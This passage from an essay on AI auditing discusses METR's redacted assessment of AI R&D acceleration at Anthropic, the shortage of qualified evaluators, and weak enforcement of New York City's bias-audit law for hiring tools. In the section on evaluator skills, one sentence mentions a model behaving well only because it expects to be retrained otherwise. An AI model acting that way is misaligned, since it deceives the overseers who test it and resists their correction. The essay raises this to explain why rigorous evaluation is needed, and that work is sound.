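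In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic calls its redaction rights narrow, but METR says that for this assessment the company could redact anything that was not already public. Even a narrow reason for redacting can remove much of the evidence if it covers the figures that support a conclusion.

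A reader can therefore check some things and not others:

- **The understatement.** Anyone can compare the wording of the August report with METR's criticism. For what the private version said, readers have to rely on people who have seen it.
- **The existence of redactions.** METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.
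- **The estimate itself.** Outsiders cannot redo the analysis without the redacted data. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A second expert with the same files might reasonably have arrived at 1.5.
- **The redactions themselves.** Nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether each one was necessary.

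Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Its October announcement gives further reasons for keeping some material private: criminals could use it, or it may be commercially sensitive, as details of training and computing power are. The concern about acceleration is a real safety argument, because if companies are improving AI too fast, publishing the methods that made one of them faster could make the problem worse. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

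A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The company's agreement is some reassurance about the estimate, but less than an admission against its own interest would be, because a company may also benefit from a reputation for fast progress.

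A review's formal terms don't predict how much readers will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their review was lightweight and relied only on the company's internal risk report, so it may have contained fewer secrets. The terms still matter because, under a veto, readers see only the reviews the company allows and might not notice if one were suppressed.

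Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that confidential audits are premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims about this that an auditor could verify. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. When an accountant reports that a company's accounts follow the rules, readers know which rules the accountant applied. But experts disagree about how to assess AI risk, so a reader of METR's estimate has to trust METR's choice of method as well as its honesty.

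Others can check an auditor's work even if the full report is not published. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the unredacted report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. A second evaluator could also read METR's evidence and say whether it supports a factor of about two, without revealing any of it. Either approach would help only if the people reading the material understood the subject as well as METR does.

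### Too few qualified auditors

Qualified evaluators are scarce because the work requires unusual skills. They have to know how to test the most capable models and how those tests can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it expects its developers to retrain it if it doesn't. Access does not make up for a lack of these skills. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also stressed the importance of evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

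Apollo's pilot involved six people over four months, or up to 24 person-months of work, on one kind of risk at one company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. If each kind took as much work as Apollo's pilot, auditing the six companies in the White House accord once a year would occupy up to 48 people full-time.

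Even a profession with only 48 jobs could be hard to staff, because the rules that protect auditors' independence shrink the supply. Suppose 200 people in the world could do this work, but 120 of them work for AI companies and another 40 left one within the past two years. A two-year cooling-off period would leave 40 auditors for the 48 jobs. Some of those 40 would probably own shares in an AI company or be married to someone who works at one, and the body that oversees auditors would want to hire from the same group.

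Lowering the standard would fill the posts quickly, but with auditors who do not know what to look for. Brundage and colleagues suggest instead that organisations with different strengths form consortia or subcontract to each other. A security firm could examine how a company stores its models while a research group tests what the models can do. Large consultancies may supply some of the staff. Anthropic already works with Accenture and SecureBio, though it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

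For now, companies turn to the same few organisations. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A flaw in how it measures acceleration could affect its findings at several companies, and few people outside those companies would be qualified to notice.

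## From audit to consequence: New York City's bias audit law

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators in, but New York City has made some audits compulsory. In July 2023, it began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state officials have since checked how many employers published an audit, what the audits contained, and what the city did about them.

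### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that ranks applications, to help choose whom to hire or promote in the city. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

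The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Auditors use the same impact ratio as in Lam and colleagues' criteria, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. They calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool advances 320 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75.

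American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to advance 16 more women. The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool unchanged. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law relies on publicity. Informed job seekers are supposed to avoid biased tools, and employers to demand fairer ones. But an applicant who sees a poor ratio has no general right to ask for a human decision instead. Employers have to offer one only where another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

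### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the disclosures the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Most of the 391 came from a list of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants.

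The study does not show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If one employer bases 51 percent of its decision on a software score and 49 percent on an interview, and another employer using the same software weights the two equally, only the first needs an audit. Outsiders cannot tell which employer that is because they cannot see the weights.

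An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered by the law, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether the employer had to publish an audit. Of the 267 employers in their study that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published one. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish was about 5 percent if the law applied to all 267, and 100 percent if it applied only to those 14. The researchers also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

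Some employers did withhold audits. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

An employer can have a financial reason to keep a poor result private. Under New York City's Local Law 144, a first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, with each day counted as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year at $547,500. If an employer thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being fined that much, the expected cost of withholding the report is about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.75 would have an expected cost of $10,000 if it raised the chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by half a percentage point.

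### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and employers put the reports in different places. Some employers also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each concerning a particular tool and kind of job. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

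The reports often omitted facts that readers need. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers could not find when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose this. In 62 percent, they could not identify the job, which employers do not have to disclose. Without a version number, they also could not tell whether a change in the ratios from 2023 to 2024 came from a change in the tool.

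Missing information about applicants caused more trouble. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate:

selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Here *x* is the number of people whose group is unknown, and the other figures count the known members of the group. Suppose a tool selects 32 percent of men and 300 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.94. It also processes 500 people of unknown sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 300 / 1,500, or 20 percent, and the ratio would be 0.63. If all 500 were women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.67.

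Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. The calculation shows that many of the published ratios could not rule out bias, though it does not show that the tools were biased.

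Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a large employer's tool advances 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,850 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.95. A small employer uses the same tool with a stricter cut-off and advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the small employer can publish it. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share results from the same analyses, and readers could not tell why.

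Auditors may also use test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16 percent of the reports relied on test data. In one case, the auditor used a random number function to generate scores for invented applicants. Random scores will usually produce similar rates for every group, regardless of how the real tool behaves.

Even complete, genuine data can mislead if the measure does not match how the employer uses the tool. For a tool that scores applicants, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 200 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, it has selected 15 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

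The two studies report different rates of low ratios largely because one counted individual ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 ratios (2.3 percent) were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 in each. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 percent chance of being low, about half of the reports would contain at least one. It is therefore common for an audit to contain a low ratio, which may reflect chance in a small group. This is another reason to want to know how many people each ratio is based on.

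Some vendors claimed more than their audits could support. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

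### The auditors' experience

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom were auditors or offered related services. Not every firm with published audits agreed to take part. The auditors mostly approved of the law's aims but thought it was a weak way to achieve them.

The auditors' main practical difficulty arose because the law put the duty on employers. The employer hires the auditor, but the vendor often holds the data, and the law gave the auditor no direct claim on the vendor. Vendors resisted handing over the data, citing trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements, and one auditor described having to be aggressive with them.

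Once auditors had the data, the rules left them a lot of freedom to choose which of it to use. One said that a dishonest auditor could easily select rows "that would give stellar results". Some clients also did not record applicants' race or sex. The rules forbid guessing these, but auditors reported that people still inferred them from names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the American population is. If it assumed the same of the people the tool selected, the impact ratio would be 1 whatever the tool did.

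The interviews also show how loosely people interpreted "independent". Some early auditors worked for another department of the employer they were auditing. Others sold advice to the clients they audited, and disagreed about whether this was acceptable. Two interviewees pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit. One auditor thought that working closely with clients had improved their data and therefore the audit. Both views may be right, since an auditor who helps a client improve its data also has a reason to approve of the result.

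### What the city's inspectors missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarises them. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and carried out the HireVue audits with matching results, so the firm has an interest in stricter enforcement.

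The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the way companies published the results. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had not followed its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

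The 17 cases are only potential violations. The comparison is also limited to companies that had published audits, which the city found through research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Far more companies published none. But both sets of reviewers examined the same companies, so differences between the companies cannot explain the gap between one and 17.

Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during the period. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of their calls never reached the agency, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants would have struggled even to get that far if an employer hid its tool, because they would not have known there was anything to complain about.

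Sources differ on whether the agency had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it could have done so and rarely did. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, gave a different explanation, telling the city council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga said the agency would continue with an "education-first approach".

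The agency told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, track when each audit is due and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to find out why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified. With so few complaints, most employers would go unexamined even if the agency investigated each complaint carefully.

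The agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of several early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. A bill before the city council would also create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI. These changes address the agency's lack of staff and expertise, but penalties for missing or defective audits would be better evidence that employers are now held accountable for them.

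### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

An audit can also miss unequal treatment by measuring the wrong part of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studies Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. An analyst there turns an employer's requirements into search terms, runs the search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and chooses a shortlist from the results. The study used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

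Women made up 51.5 percent of the registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference. The shortlists for particular kinds of job were less equal:

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
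| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women therefore competed about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but did worse for full-time and better-paid ones. An auditor who looked only at total hires would have missed this difference. Brundage and colleagues would call the mistake an abstraction error, although here a reassuring total hid the differences between types of job.

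The study cannot show what caused the gaps. It had no data on qualifications or experience, and 24 percent of the records lacked the candidate's gender. TalentClue keeps its matching method secret. Analysts can filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records when they do, which search terms they choose or why they reject someone. The data contain no candidates aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

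Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, goes too far in arguing that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. New York's auditors count who moves forward at the stage where the employer uses the tool, and shortlisting was such a stage in Barcelona. In 2017 men's shortlisting rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's, and the overall rate was about 18 percent. This implies a ratio of women's rate to men's of roughly 0.7, low enough to stand out in a New York report. By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points and the overall rate to about 9 percent, which implies a ratio of nearly 0.9. An audit that year would have looked reassuring, because New York's rules do not require separate figures for full-time or better-paid jobs.

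### Three failures and a missing duty

The problems in New York call for different remedies. More inspectors would solve only some of them.

| Failure | Examples | What more inspectors could do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Nobody knows the race or sex of many applicants; vendors withhold data; reports do not identify the tool's version | Demand better records in future, but not recover data that nobody collected |
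| Scope | Employers judge whether their tool counts; audits cover race and sex but not age or disability; vendors have no duties | Challenge an employer's judgement, but not widen the law |
| Enforcement | The agency waited for complaints and overlooked most of the potential violations that the state's staff found | Find missing and defective audits, and penalise employers |

The law's inadequate scope was partly deliberate. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools, while civil society groups warned that employers would use that definition to exempt themselves. A public list of every employer that uses hiring software, including those that consider themselves exempt, would let inspectors and researchers check whether they are exempt.

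Correcting all three failures would still leave the law without a consequence for a poor result. An employer with perfect records, a tool clearly covered by the law and an honest auditor could publish a ratio of 0.3 every year. Auditability is not enough for accountability, and in New York no forum has to judge the ratios or require an employer to explain them. Legislators could add such a requirement without banning every tool with a ratio below 0.8. The law could require the employer to explain a low ratio to the agency and show that no fairer method would work as well, and let the agency suspend the tool if the explanation is inadequate.

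The EU's Digital Services Act goes further in this direction for the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year. The European Commission designates these companies, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and publishes their names, so a missing report is a visible breach and null compliance can hardly arise. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. With either of the last two, the auditor also recommends changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will make them or why it won't.

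After a negative opinion, the Commission must still establish a breach before it can impose a penalty. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under the Act. But it had opened that case in December 2023, before the first yearly audits were complete, so the fine is weak evidence that audits lead to sanctions. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, as New York's employers do. The European scheme is better at making a company respond to an audit than at protecting the auditor's independence.

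### What the law achieved

Local Law 144 has had some effects despite weak enforcement. Before it, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Researchers can now compare 116 audits. The Comptroller's staff could test the city's inspectors only because some companies had published their audits. Employers also published many impact ratios below 0.8, so the public record includes unfavorable results.

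Some auditors reported changes inside companies. One told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to discuss responsible use of AI and had written down, in a single document, how their system worked. Some clients who had been reluctant to share data gave full access once the first results suggested a problem. These accounts come from auditors who hope to sell the same clients more work, but a company plausibly learns something from having to assemble its records.

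The law also discouraged some employers from using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some gave them up altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. If a tool selects women at 75 percent of the rate for men, replacing it with recruiters helps women if the recruiters select them at 90 percent of the men's rate, but hurts them if that figure is 60 percent, which the employer would no longer have to publish.
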